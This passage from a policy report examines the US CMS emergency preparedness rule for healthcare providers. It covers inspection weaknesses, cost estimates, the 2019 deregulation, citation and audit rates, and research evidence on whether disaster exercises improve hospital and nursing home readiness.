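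Fourteen agencies, about a quarter, reported problems with their inspectors' expertise. New inspectors typically lacked a background in emergency preparedness, and agencies found it hard to build this knowledge and keep it when people left. A health inspection team at a nursing home must include a registered nurse, but nobody on it has to have worked in emergency management. Fire-safety inspectors often come from the state fire marshal's office. CMS does require inspectors to take a 24-hour online course on the emergency rule.

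Thirty-five agencies complained about CMS's guidance, many because it lacked detail. They said inspectors interpreted the requirements differently and did not know how bad a plan had to be to be cited. The questions were open-ended, so other agencies may have had the same problems without mentioning them.

HHS OIG's own analysis supported the complaint. CMS told inspectors what to collect for all 26 requirements, but for 25 of them at least one procedure did not explain how to assess what they had collected. This count is rather harsh, since one gap was enough to mark down a whole requirement, and HHS OIG left out the interpretive guidance because inspectors can ignore it. Still, the problem is clear for the exercise requirement, one of HHS OIG's two main examples. The procedures don't tell inspectors to check that the home's analysis of an exercise found the gaps, or that the home dealt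 with all of them. They also don't explain how to write a citation if the documents exist but their content is worrying.

HHS OIG suggested having inspectors check that every gap found in an exercise led to a documented change in the emergency programme.

Inspections can miss serious problems with emergency planning. Before Hurricane Ida in 2021, seven Louisiana nursing homes evacuated to the same temporary shelter, which could not safely hold all their residents. State officials confirmed five deaths among the residents there. Inspectors had not cited any of the homes for emergency planning in their last three inspections. The state agency said it was not responsible for assessing the contents of the homes' plans, and that it was unclear who was.

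HHS OIG thought that the lack of detailed guidance might explain such cases, though it could not show that a better inspection would have prevented these deaths. Its 2006 and 2012 reports had also found that homes with poor plans passed their inspections. The 2016 rule specified in much more detail what a plan must contain, but inspectors could still pass a plan without checking whether it would work. After the disaster, HHS OIG imposed the heaviest sanction by excluding the homes and, in 2022, their owner from federal health care programmes.

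Some states have gone further than CMS asks. Eleven agencies had developed their own training or tools for inspectors, and 18 shared information with emergency managers or other partners before disasters. Three agencies exchanged information about which facilities had taken part in exercises. In one state, nursing homes must send their plans to the county emergency management agency, whose comments inspectors can then use. Another agency teaches its inspectors to ask whether a home's transport company or food supplier has made the same promise to other facilities. Asking this would have exposed the useless transport contracts of 2005, and inspectors don't need to be specialists to ask it.

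The agencies reported these successes themselves, and HHS OIG did not test whether plans improved as a result. Still, the successes suggest that inspectors can examine the substance of a plan without a new regulation.

HHS OIG recommended that CMS tell inspectors how to assess the content of nursing homes' documents, and that it encourage state agencies to share information with each other and with their emergency partners. CMS agreed with both, but promised only to "explore the most effective and efficient way" to carry them out. It pointed to its existing guidance, the online course and a yearly skills test for inspectors, introduced in 2023. It had also told HHS OIG that it lacked the authority to make state agencies share information with their partners before an emergency. In early July 2026, HHS OIG still listed both recommendations as unimplemented.

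CMS itself checks some of the states' work on nursing homes. Its *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026) includes emergency preparedness in that year's inspections by federal staff. A change to the regulation looks less likely. CMS sent a proposed rule on nursing home emergency preparedness to the White House budget office in October 2023, but according to LeadingAge, the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025, before CMS had published it for comment.

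## What do the exercises cost, and why was the rule loosened in 2019?

CMS estimates that the emergency preparedness rule costs providers $401.1 million a year in staff time, including $47.7 million, or about 12 percent, for exercises. By the same estimate, a hospital without Joint Commission accreditation spends $2,889 a year on exercises, and an accredited one spends nothing. Both figures reflect how CMS counts, and neither is a good guide to the cost of running an exercise with a building full of staff. The 2019 changes saved hospitals time mainly on reviewing documents and training staff, while outpatient providers had their required exercises cut from two a year to one.

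### How CMS counts the hours

The estimates come from the statement on paperwork costs that CMS prepared for its February 2026 application to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, OMB must approve the records and reports that federal agencies require from the public, and the agencies must estimate how much time these take. OMB's last approval for this rule expired in January 2023, and CMS was applying to reinstate it.

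For each task, CMS multiplies the number of providers by the hours the task takes and by an hourly cost. The total is 1,251,158 hours a year, with 148,499 of them for exercises. (On the request form, CMS gives 1,215,158 hours, but the dollar total fits the higher number, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

CMS assumes that three people do the work: an administrator at $129 an hour, a registered nurse at $91 and a facilities director at $101. These rates are roughly double the average wages in federal statistics for May 2023, to allow for benefits and overheads. CMS calls the combined rate "blended", but the amounts in its tables work out at $321 an hour, which is the sum of the three rates, not their average. Each hour that CMS counts is therefore an hour's work by all three people. The nine hours it allows a hospital for exercises are 27 hours of staff time, and the whole rule takes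 about 3.75 million hours.

CMS took many of its hours from the 2016 and 2019 rules, and it is also possible that those were already the combined time of everyone involved. If so, CMS should have used the average rate of $107, and the exercises would cost a hospital $963 a year, a third of the official figure.

The table sets out the estimates for a single hospital at $321 an hour.

| Task | Hospital without Joint Commission accreditation | Hospital with it |
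|---|---|---|
| First risk assessment (new hospitals only) | 34 hours, $10,914 | Not counted |
| First emergency plan (new hospitals only) | 62 hours, $19,902 | Not counted |
| First policies and procedures (new hospitals only) | 33 hours, $10,593 | 17 hours, $5,457 |
| Review of the plan, yearly average | 22 hours, $7,062 | 22 hours, $7,062 |
| Exercises, every year | 9 hours, $2,889 | Not counted |

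On these figures, a hospital spends more than twice as long reviewing its plan as testing it. Across all providers, plan reviews take 675,696 hours and cost $216.9 million a year, more than half the rule's total cost. The statement is about paperwork, which helps explain why testing takes up so little of the estimate even though exercises are the rule's most distinctive requirement. Nine hours would be about enough for three managers to prepare two modest exercises and write them up, but it doesn't include the time of the people who take part.

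### Why accredited hospitals and nursing homes are missing

When an agency estimates a paperwork burden, it can leave out anything that organisations would do in the normal course of business. CMS treats much of what accredited hospitals do as "usual and customary" in this sense, because the Joint Commission's standards already required it. CMS decides task by task, and it judged that accredited hospitals' existing risk assessments were good enough but their policies and procedures were not. It therefore still counts 17 hours of work on policies and procedures for a new accredited hospital.

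This is a fair way to estimate what a new rule adds, but it works less well ten years later. Under the rule, the Joint Commission can no longer drop its exercises, so some of what counts as normal business is now a legal duty. The zero also lowers the national total. At $2,889 each, the 1,121 hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation account for about $3.2 million a year. If CMS counted all 4,417 hospitals, the total would be $12.8 million.

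The $401.1 million excludes nursing homes, although they have some of the heaviest duties under the rule. CMS does not have to estimate their paperwork because the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987 exempted the federal rules for nursing homes from the Paperwork Reduction Act. Transplant programmes have no separate estimate because CMS counts their work under the hospitals they belong to.

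### What a real exercise would add

Suppose 60 staff at the hypothetical riverside hospital spend four hours on the county's chemical-spill exercise. At the nurse's rate of $91 an hour, their time costs $21,840. A two-hour tabletop exercise for 12 managers, at the average rate of $107 an hour, adds $2,568. The year's exercises then cost roughly $24,400, more than eight times what CMS allows, excluding the time needed to plan them and write reports. The attendance figures are invented, and a large teaching hospital might involve several hundred people.

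Staff time is one of several omitted costs. If nurses leave a ward to take part, the hospital may have to pay others to cover for them. If it closes an operating theatre or a section of the emergency department for the morning, it loses income and some patients wait longer. The fire service, the ambulance crews and the county's emergency managers pay for their own time, so their share would not appear in a hospital's accounts. Props, software and outside consultants cost extra.

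The arithmetic can also overstate the cost. Staff who take part during a quiet shift would have been paid anyway, and half of the $91 is benefits and overheads that the hospital owes regardless. Hospitals can also keep costs down because CMS's guidance accepts a drill as the main exercise of the year. A small hospital that practises evacuating one ward and later holds a tabletop exercise may spend little more than $2,889. The cost depends far more on how seriously a hospital takes the exercises than on the wording of the rule, so a mandate that costs hospitals little may not be useful.

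### Help from grants and coalitions

The rule provides no funding. The federal health department separately funds preparedness through the Hospital Preparedness Program, which makes grants to states, territories and a few large cities. Local healthcare coalitions carry out much of this work.

A coalition lets hospitals share the fixed costs of an exercise. It can write one scenario, bring in the fire service and the county, and invite every hospital and nursing home in the area, so that each member supplies only its own staff and analysis. This helps small hospitals most, because a realistic scenario takes about as long to write for 25 beds as for 500. If a coalition lost its funding, its members would still have to run two exercises a year, but they could meet the main requirement with an in-house functional exercise. They might then stop practicing with outside partners, which is the hardest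 part for a hospital to arrange alone.

Hospitals can also get free advice from ASPR TRACIE. Its *CMS EP Rule* collects links to material that helps providers comply, and its specialists answer questions one to one.

### The argument of 2018 and 2019

CMS proposed loosening the rule in September 2018, ten months after providers had to start complying. The proposal was part of a package in which CMS (2018) set out to reform Medicare regulations it considered unnecessary, obsolete or excessively burdensome. CMS argued that every hour a nurse or manager spends satisfying a regulation is an hour not spent on patients. The hospitals' national association, AHA (2018), reported that Seema Verma, then head of CMS, presented the package as a way to ease the burden while maintaining a focus on quality and safety.

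CMS (2018) said in a fact sheet that its changes to the emergency preparedness requirements would make them less complex, and that facilities would still have to keep patients safe and services running. CMS estimated that the changes would save $143 million a year, according to AAPC, a professional body for medical coders.

Part of this saving depended on a change in CMS's accounting. In 2016, CMS assumed that most facilities would review their plans every year anyway, so it counted the cost for only four kinds of provider: community mental health centres, organ procurement organisations, psychiatric residential treatment facilities for young people, and outpatient hospices. After hearing from providers, it estimated the cost of a yearly review for all of them, then halved it because reviews would now be required only every two years. CMS was therefore claiming a saving on reviews that, by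 its own earlier assumption, most facilities would have done without the rule. The providers may well have been right that the reviews took real time, but CMS still treats the review of policies and procedures as ordinary business that costs nothing extra, and it is hard to see why it should treat a plan so differently from the procedures that carry it out.

CMS finalized the changes in September 2019. Chief Healthcare Executive quoted Verma as saying she had heard "time and again" that unnecessary regulations raised providers' costs and took time away from patients. CMS (2019) expected the whole package of burden reductions, which covered much more than emergency preparedness, to save about $800 million a year through 2028. Emergency preparedness made up a little under a fifth of that, if its final estimate stayed close to the proposed one. CMS also had a political reason to count savings,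 because an executive order on reducing regulatory costs required agencies to track them.

The argument against the changes is that plans go out of date quickly, as staff leave, telephone numbers change and suppliers take on other commitments. With training every two years, a nurse can also start a hurricane season 23 months after last practising the procedures. CMS says that every two years is the minimum and that it expects facilities to update their programmes more often, especially after a real emergency, although a facility that has had no emergency and made no important changes can wait the full two years.

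CMS did not extend the looser schedule to nursing homes, where the evidence of failure was strongest and the residents are least able to look after themselves. For hospitals, it relaxed the reviews and training but not the number of exercises, which seems sensible. HHS OIG's nursing home reports had shown that a written plan is weak evidence of readiness, so an extra review of the plan was probably worth less than an exercise that might reveal its flaws. On CMS's current numbers, halving the reviews also saves each hospital $7,062 a year, while abolishing both exercises would save $2,889.

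The cut in exercises for outpatient providers is harder to defend. Dialysis patients go home each evening, but they need treatment several times a week, so if their centre floods, they need somewhere else to go within days.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration returned to the same argument in 2025, when CMS asked for ideas on deregulating Medicare and suggested that some conditions of participation duplicate state requirements or have no measurable effect on the quality of care. The exercises could be open to the second criticism, since it is difficult to measure the effect of practising for a disaster that may not come.

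A proposed rule reached OMB on July 2, 2026, and LeadingAge (2026) expected it to draw on the replies to such requests. CMS issued it on November 5 as *Cutting Administrative Requirements for Excellence in Patient Care*. The review behind the rule covered 21 types of provider and supplier, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026), and CMS expects the changes to save $320 million and more than 3.26 million hours of staff time. That is about $98 an hour, close to the $107 average in the emergency preparedness statement and far below $321. The savings may include more than wages, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that CMS overstated the cost of the emergency rule.

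The summary in National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* (2026) lists no change to the emergency exercises. CMS does propose to remove staff training requirements for the similar-sounding "emergency services readiness", which concerns a hospital's ability to treat patients who arrive needing urgent care. These requirements are much newer than the 2016 rule and belong to a different section of the regulations. The National Rural Health Association had asked CMS to drop the readiness provisions altogether, arguing in its *CMS Regulatory Relief RFI* that they duplicate existing conditions on emergency care and the federal law that requires hospitals to screen and stabilise emergency patients.

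The proposal would also update the fire-safety and standby-power codes that providers must follow. CMS is taking comments until January 2027, so the final version could change.

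## How many providers comply?

Between 2022 and 2024, inspectors cited 27.7 percent of the facilities they visited for at least one failing in emergency preparedness. The figure was nearly 41 percent for hospitals and 15.1 percent for critical access hospitals. Most providers therefore appear to comply, but these rates probably leave out the accreditors' inspections, which cover most hospitals. HHS OIG also audited 154 nursing homes in 2018 and 2019 and found at least one safety failing at all but four.

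### The 2022 to 2024 figures

The figures come from the analysis that CMS and ASPR TRACIE published in 2026, which covers seven types of provider. A trade magazine article, Health Facilities Management's *CMS data highlights opportunities to advance emergency preparedness*, reports the results for hospitals and counts psychiatric hospitals in the 41 percent. Hospitals and critical access hospitals most often fell short on five requirements:

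- emergency power
- testing the emergency plan, which is where the exercises come in
- food, water and other supplies for patients and staff
- the emergency plan and its regular review
- the risk assessment, including the needs of the hospital's patients

For nursing homes, LeadingAge Ohio's *Survey Tip of the Week* (2026) puts testing at the top of CMS's list, ahead of the plan, emergency power, supplies and staff training. So quite different kinds of provider seem to have trouble with exercises, but neither publication gives the share of providers that inspectors cited under E-0039, the tag for the exercise requirement.

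### The first ten months

*Learning from the CMS Emergency Preparedness Rule and Looking Forward* (Harvey, Blondiaux and colleagues, 2018), a conference presentation by federal and Virginia officials, covered inspections from November 15, 2017 to September 30, 2018. State agencies inspected 28,171 of the 74,747 providers under the rule and cited 6,251, or 22 percent of those inspected. They issued 19,620 citations in all, about three per cited provider.

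Inspectors cited providers under the exercise requirement 1,769 times, more than under any other requirement. If each of these citations went to a different provider, inspectors faulted the exercises of 6.3 percent of the providers they visited, or 28 percent of those they cited for anything. Some providers had failed to hold the exercises, and others could not document that they had taken part. Another 1,250 citations concerned the broader duty to keep a training and testing programme.

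If the same share of cited providers were still being cited for exercises in 2022 to 2024, about 8 percent of inspected facilities would have had such a citation. This is only a rough guess, because CMS cut the number of exercises required of outpatient providers in 2019, and the COVID-19 exemption excused many other providers from their full-scale exercise during part of the later period. Providers therefore had fewer exercises to miss.

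The rates for 2018 varied a lot between types of provider:

| Type of provider | Number under the rule | Share inspected | Share of those inspected with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | 15,712 | 90% | 22% |
| Home health agencies | 12,257 | 20% | 14% |
| Dialysis centres | 7,345 | 31% | 17% |
| Hospitals | 6,569 | 29% | 4% |
| Homes for people with intellectual disabilities | 6,050 | 77% | 37% |
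| Surgical centres | 5,867 | 15% | 27% |
| Hospices | 4,945 | 22% | 9% |
| Rural health clinics | 4,458 | 11% | 27% |
| Outpatient physical and speech therapy | 2,084 | 10% | 37% |
| Comprehensive outpatient rehabilitation | 184 | 16% | 59% |

Nursing homes made up half of the providers inspected, so the national rate of 22 percent mostly reflects their results. The worst rate in the table, 59 percent, comes from only about 30 rehabilitation centres. State agencies had not yet inspected any of the 8,715 federally qualified health centres.

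Exercises were the most common failing at home health agencies and surgical centres. They ranked fifth at nursing homes and were not in the top five at hospitals, where inspectors most often objected to the training programme and to supplies for patients and staff. By 2022 to 2024, exercises had entered the top five for hospitals.

According to Harvey and colleagues, every cited provider had corrected its failings, and CMS had not ended any Medicare agreements over the new rule.

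### Whether accreditors' inspections count

Harvey and colleagues left out inspections by accrediting organisations. CMS and ASPR TRACIE have probably not changed their method since. Accreditors cite hospitals under their own standards, so someone would have to translate thousands of findings into CMS's tags before adding them to the total.

If accreditors' inspections are missing, the 41 percent applies to an unusual group of hospitals. It would include the 500 or so without accreditation and any accredited ones that a state agency visited to investigate a complaint or check an accreditor's work. There would be no national citation rate for the typical accredited hospital.

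Validation surveys, in which state inspectors check accreditors' work by examining accredited facilities themselves, may give a better picture. CMS reports on these surveys to Congress and says its next report will cover 2022 to 2024. If state inspectors found many emergency preparedness failings that accreditors had missed, accredited hospitals might not be doing much better than unaccredited ones.

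The 2018 figure for hospitals has a different problem. The two percentages, 4 and nearly 41, are hardly comparable, so the increase is weak evidence that standards fell. The 6,569 hospitals in the earlier analysis must include critical access hospitals, since the analysis has no separate category for them and CMS counts fewer than 5,000 other hospitals. The later period is also more than three times as long, which gave each hospital more chances to receive a citation.

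The number of hospitals inspected in 2018 also seems too high. A share of 29 percent means about 1,900 hospitals in ten months, but only some 500 hospitals and perhaps 1,000 critical access hospitals lacked accreditation. At one inspection every three years, the states would have made around 440 routine visits to these hospitals in that period. The other visits were presumably complaint investigations or checks on accreditors, and an inspector investigating a patient's fall has no particular reason to read the emergency plan.

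If inspectors looked at emergency preparedness only on routine visits, the 76 or so hospitals they cited would be about 17 percent of those they examined for it. That is close to the later rate for critical access hospitals. The calculation is speculative, but it suggests that compliance among hospitals was never as high as 96 percent.

### Why critical access hospitals do better

Critical access hospitals have the same duties under the rule as other hospitals, so the gap between 15.1 percent and nearly 41 percent cannot come from the requirements. The most likely explanation is how hospitals are chosen for inspection. State agencies routinely inspect most critical access hospitals. They inspect accredited hospitals mainly when something may have gone wrong, and they have to choose some of the non-accredited ones because they expect poor care there. Hospitals with problems would therefore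 be overrepresented in the group behind the 41 percent figure.

Psychiatric hospitals probably do not explain the whole gap. If inspectors cited 60 percent of psychiatric hospitals and 15.1 percent of other hospitals (the rate for critical access hospitals), psychiatric hospitals would have to make up 58 percent of the combined group to bring its rate to 41 percent. Even if inspectors had cited every psychiatric hospital they visited, that share would have to be 31 percent.

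Repeated visits could matter more. If inspectors have an independent 15.1 percent chance of citing a hospital on each visit, they will cite 39 percent of hospitals at least once in three visits. Few hospitals have three full inspections in three years, but a hospital with repeated complaints might have several partial inspections.

Hospital size may also affect the citation rates, in either direction. A large hospital has more departments to train and more generators to test, but a small one may have nobody whose main job is emergency planning. Critical access hospitals may also simply be better prepared. The rates can't show which explanation is right, because the same inspectors did not visit both groups for the same reasons. The 15.1 percent is probably a fair estimate for critical access hospitals, but the 41 percent is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate for American hospitals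 as a whole.

### What auditors found in 154 nursing homes

HHS OIG looked at nursing homes more closely, making unannounced visits to 154 homes in eight states between January 2018 and November 2019. Its *Audits of Nursing Home Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness in Eight States* (2022) reports 2,233 failings at 150 of the homes. Of these, 1,094 concerned fire safety and other building hazards, such as blocked exits and untested sprinklers, and 1,139 concerned emergency preparedness.

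The emergency preparedness failings included 331 in communication plans, 229 in emergency plans, 194 in plans for evacuating, sheltering and tracking residents, and 140 in supplies and power. Some homes had copied their plans from a template without adapting them. Several homes had plans containing the same phrase about "a rigorously maintained generator", and one of these homes had no generator.

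The remaining 245 failings, about a fifth of the total, concerned training and testing. Some homes had not held their full-scale exercise or their second exercise of the year, and some had held exercises but not analysed them. Others had not trained new staff or repeated the training each year. HHS OIG does not count these problems separately, so the number of missed exercises and missing analyses is unknown.

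The 245 failings fall under three of CMS's tags. If the auditors recorded each tag no more than once per home, at least 82 of the 154 homes had a failing in training or testing. The results by state, in the order in which the visits began, were:

| State | Visits | Homes | Emergency preparedness failings | Of which training and testing | Training and testing failings per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
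| New York | January to April 2018 | 20 | 219 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Florida | July to November 2018 | 20 | 87 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Missouri | July to November 2018 | 20 | 149 | 46 | 2.3 |
| California | September to December 2018 | 19 | 188 | 28 | 1.5 |
| Illinois | October to December 2018 | 15 | 184 | 29 | 1.9 |
| North Carolina | December 2018 to May 2019 | 20 | 124 | 35 | 1.8 |
| Texas | February to May 2019 | 20 | 55 | 28 | 1.4 |
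| Iowa | July to November 2019 | 20 | 133 | 35 | 1.8 |

Homes in the first five states audited had an average of 8.8 emergency preparedness failings each, compared with 5.2 in the last three. Some of the early failings may have occurred because providers were still adjusting to the rule, since the auditors reached New York only two months after compliance became mandatory. But the average for training and testing was 1.6 in both groups. In Texas, where homes had the fewest emergency preparedness failings, half of those failings were in training and testing.

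The comparison is between different homes in different states, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The pattern is plausible, though, because a home can write a missing policy in an afternoon but has to organise training and exercises every year, with staff who keep changing. HHS OIG named staff turnover as one cause of the failings, along with poor oversight by managers and state agencies.

HHS OIG then made four recommendations to CMS, none of them about exercises. It asked CMS to consider rules on faulty fire alarms and carbon monoxide detectors, work towards mandatory fire-safety training for staff, and enable states to inspect the worst homes more often.

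### Difficulties that the rule does not mention

In June 2022, HHS OIG asked nursing homes what they found difficult about preparing for emergencies. It sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 199 homes in areas that FEMA rated at high risk of natural disasters, and 168 replied. *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies* (HHS OIG, 2023) presents the results as estimates for all 3,097 homes in those areas.

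The administrators rated 49 activities that help a home look after its residents in an emergency. The rule does not specify these activities, so a home can meet every requirement and still struggle with them. An estimated 77 percent of homes had a moderate or major difficulty with at least one. Only 24 percent had received an emergency preparedness citation at their latest inspection, which implies that at least 53 percent had such a difficulty but no citation.

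The 77 percent counts every home that reported at least one of the 49 difficulties, but those homes reported 14 on average, so the figure does not come from isolated complaints. Still, an administrator who worries about buses may be better prepared than one who has never thought about them.

The hardest tasks depended on commitments from other people. For example, 48 percent of homes had trouble getting enough staff to commit to helping with an evacuation, and 45 percent had trouble making sure their transport company would not promise the same vehicles to a neighbouring home. One administrator said the home paid a retainer for buses, but the company often withdrew them at the last minute. More than a third of homes had no agreement with a transport company, and most of these planned to use their own vehicles or rely on residents' families.

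Only 15 percent of homes reported trouble getting staff to take part in drills, training and similar activities, yet testing is a common citation. The question was about attendance, and a home with willing staff can still miss its community exercise or forget to document it.

The questionnaire also suggests why an exercise may miss the most serious weaknesses. A home can meet the requirement with a tabletop exercise in which the buses arrive on time and the night shift stays on, without finding out that the bus company has promised the same buses to three other homes. To test this, the home would have to involve the bus company, or at least have the facilitator announce halfway through that the buses are not coming.

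Outside partners could help, but an estimated 27 percent of homes did not take part in their local healthcare coalition. The share was 38 percent among homes without a transport agreement and 20 percent among those with one. HHS OIG noted that homes without agreements were more likely to be in rural areas, where there may be few or no transport companies, so joining a coalition would not necessarily help them secure transport.

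### Why auditors found so much more than inspectors

The auditors found failings at 97 percent of the homes they visited, while inspectors cited 22 percent of nursing homes for emergency preparedness failings in 2018. The auditors' figure is higher partly because it includes homes whose only failing was something like a propped-open fire door. HHS OIG does not say how many of the audited homes failed on emergency preparedness.

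The number of failings is a fairer comparison. The auditors found 7.4 emergency preparedness failings per home. Inspectors visited about 14,100 nursing homes in the first ten months, and even if all 19,620 of their citations had gone to nursing homes, the average would have been 1.4. The auditors therefore found at least five times as many failings per home as the inspectors did.

CMS replied to the audit that the homes were not typical, because HHS OIG had chosen 15 to 20 per state without statistical sampling, partly based on their number of high-risk deficiencies. The results therefore did not measure compliance in general, though CMS accepted that they revealed "persistent problems at select low-performing nursing homes". This is a good objection to any claim that 97 percent of American nursing homes are unsafe. It is a weaker defense of the inspections, because inspectors ought to find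 many failings at bad homes too.

The auditors used the same federal requirements and tags as the inspectors, but they may have counted failings differently. A home without a communication plan also lacks the contact lists and backup telephones that the plan should include. An auditor could record each as a separate failing, while an inspector might write one citation.

Auditors also looked only at fire safety and emergency preparedness, while state inspectors reviewed the emergency plan as part of a larger inspection. The states had little time to spare. According to CMS, complaint investigations grew by more than 5,500 between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, while funding for inspections stayed at $397 million. Inspectors who also had to investigate complaints of neglect might reasonably spend less time checking a telephone list.

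An inspector's citation can also lead to a penalty, which could make inspectors more cautious, particularly when CMS's guidance is vague. HHS OIG blamed weak state oversight for some of the failings, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from this and how much from the choice of homes. Comparing the auditors' findings with the latest state inspection reports for the same 154 homes would help test this, but the summary does not include that comparison.

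### What a citation says about readiness

A citation under E-0039 is reasonable evidence that something is wrong with a provider's exercises, but the rate of such citations counts a hospital that held no exercise for two years the same as one that held two good exercises and lost the paperwork for one. The headline rate also counts a missing telephone number the same as a generator that does not work.

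A lack of citations is weaker evidence, as the Louisiana evacuation during Hurricane Ida showed. A nursing home in a high-risk area can pass its inspection even if its administrator doubts that the evacuation buses will come.

Changes in the citation rate over time are also hard to interpret. A rise could mean that providers are getting worse or that inspectors are getting better at finding faults. If CMS followed HHS OIG's advice and told inspectors how to judge the content of an after-action report, citations would probably rise even if providers didn't change. A regulator that aimed for a low citation rate would therefore have a reason not to give inspectors that instruction.

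The published analyses count only citations. It would be more useful to know how many of the required exercises providers held, how many gaps they found, and how many of those gaps they had closed a year later. Inspectors already ask for the documents that would contain most of this information.

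## Do the exercises improve the response to real emergencies?

The exercises probably help, but nobody has shown that patients fare better because of them. Staff who train and take part in exercises usually know more and feel more confident afterwards. After-action reports lead to some corrections, but hospitals supply the figures themselves, and many reports are too vague to act on. The studies that follow patients through hurricanes cover nursing homes, and found no difference in outcomes between homes that met the federal safety standards and homes that did not.

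Any of these results could hold without the others. A nurse can learn the evacuation route even if nobody repairs the door that jammed during the drill, and patients can still die after the hospital repairs the door if no ambulances come.

### Knowledge and confidence

Most research on exercises relies on the opinions of the people who took part. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 studies of drills, tabletop exercises, full-scale exercises and other simulations from around the world. The most common measures were rating-scale questionnaires, debriefings and written tests. In one New York study, 62 people practised evacuating a building from floor to floor, with 13 healthy volunteers as patients, and then filled in a 15-question self-evaluation form. A few studies used stronger measures,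 such as electronic proximity sensors or observers with checklists.

Mahdi and colleagues scored 24 of the 29 studies as good and five as fair on a standard quality scale, which covers how researchers select and compare participants and how they measure outcomes. But a study can score well and still measure only participants' opinions. They also excluded papers about responding to disasters rather than preparing for them, so they were unlikely to find evidence from real emergencies. Their conclusion that exercises need more rigorous evaluation is easier to defend than their claim that there is "no doubt" exercises are an excellent tool.

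There is better evidence on structured training. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, a systematic review, describes four studies of courses for nurses and nursing students:

- In Turkey, 235 students rated their own preparedness 33 percent higher after a structured programme, and their belief in their own abilities rose by 32 percent.
- In China, 63 students gained knowledge and skills from a seven-hour programme, but their attitudes changed little.
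- In a second Turkish study, of 150 students, the share who felt confident rose from 23 percent to 88 percent.
- In Taiwan, researchers ran a randomised trial with 100 nurses. Those who took an intensive two-day programme were still readier for disasters up to 12 weeks later.

The Taiwanese trial is the strongest of these, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the nurses who took the course were keener to begin with. But it covered only twelve weeks. A hospital under the 2016 rule can leave two years between training sessions and perhaps six months between exercises, and the trial didn't measure how much staff would remember after that long.

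These were also courses that combined teaching with practice, so the gains cannot be credited to the exercises alone. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, notes that a drill without preparation does little for doctors' knowledge. In the study's own drill, 87 percent of participants strongly agreed that the drill was realistic, and all of them found it appropriate to their role. These ratings are useful for designing the next drill, but they are weak evidence of realism, since staff who have never been through a disaster have little to compare the drill with.

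Under the rule, the exercises are meant to find faults in the plan, and the research on this is a little more encouraging. *Incidence management system of the healthcare institutions for disaster management*, a study of Sri Lankan hospitals, cites an earlier systematic review which found that hospital drills help identify problems in command, communication, triage, patient flow and supply management. The evidence for that finding was limited.

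A drill can only reveal faults that its scenario brings out. For *Emergency planning and management in health care* (2013), a year-long study of British emergency planning, Boyd, Chambers and colleagues searched the literature, interviewed officials and read the debriefing reports from 20 small incidents. They concluded that knowledge about the effectiveness of training and exercises was lacking. They also criticised the exercises because they tended to rehearse familiar events that ran to plan and to squeeze every function and issue into the time available.

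If that is right, staff who have practised an easy scenario several times may become more confident than they should be, and a questionnaire would record their added confidence as a success.

### Whether the reports lead to corrections

After-action reports can show whether organisations learn from their failures, and the largest study of them in the health sector is not very reassuring. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) analysed 91 reports on real emergencies from a national database run by the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. Fifty-five covered the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 and 2010, and 36 covered Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. State, county and city health departments wrote most of the reports, while hospitals, universities and federal agencies together wrote only 18.

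Two reviewers independently sorted the problems that the reports described. They concentrated on three tasks: informing the public, sharing information with other organisations, and running an emergency operations centre, the room from which managers direct the response. Much the same problems came up again and again:

- In operations centres, 23 percent of the recorded problems involved confusion about roles and responsibilities. Another 17 percent involved poor knowledge or use of the Incident Command System, the standard American chain of command for emergencies, and the reports mostly blamed this on a lack of training.
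- In information sharing, 31 percent of the problems involved communication with outside partners, such as health care providers and schools. A further 27 percent involved staff who had not learned to use the technology, including conference calls and radios.

Savoia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the pandemic and the hurricanes in how often the main coordination and information-sharing problems occurred, although the numbers were small. This supports the all-hazards idea behind the CMS rule. If people are unsure who is in charge in both floods and epidemics, an exercise about one should help with the other.

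The study pooled reports from many agencies, so it does not show that any particular organisation failed to learn. One health department could have sorted out its roles after Katrina while another discovered the same problem during H1N1. To find out whether organisations fix their faults, researchers would have to follow the same organisations over several emergencies.

The study does show that many reports were poor guides to action. One agency recommended that it "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" without saying what the plan would contain. Many reports included no examples of what had gone wrong and no analysis of root causes. More than 90 percent of the hurricane reports had no observations about informing and warning the public, and it is hard to believe that the agencies had nothing to report about warnings, good or bad. A problem may therefore have occurred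 even if the report does not mention it.

*A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters* had 97 respondents, of whom 42 said that their hospital evaluated its response after activating its emergency plan. Of those 42, 30 said that the evaluation led to a revision of the plan, and the other 12 said that the plan had worked well and needed none. Hospitals that evaluated their response therefore seem to have acted on the result, but the remaining 55 respondents, more than half, did not report an evaluation. Evaluations were somewhat more common after exercises, with 42 percent reporting a structured evaluation and 23 percent some other kind.

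*Hospital disaster planning in south-western Germany*, a survey of 214 clinics, found something similar. In about 70 percent of cases, clinics that had held exercises reported correcting faults or changing their plans, and 59 percent reported more staff training. Small clinics saw more need for changes than large ones.

Both surveys relied on hospitals' reports about themselves, and changing a plan is easier than changing what people do. A hospital that finds it has too few evacuation chairs can write "obtain chairs" in its plan without obtaining any. *Emergency preparedness*, an article on the future of hospital planning, recommends corrective actions that can be tracked, followed by another test of the revised procedures. The CMS rule does not require this second test.

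Staff turnover can also undo a correction. In *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Iranian health managers who had run exercises. The managers described organisations that did not evaluate their exercises or draw up corrective plans, experienced managers who left without passing on what they knew, and leaders who saw drills as a performance. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, even in Iran, but American auditors have also blamed staff turnover for failings in nursing homes.

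### Writing for an inspector

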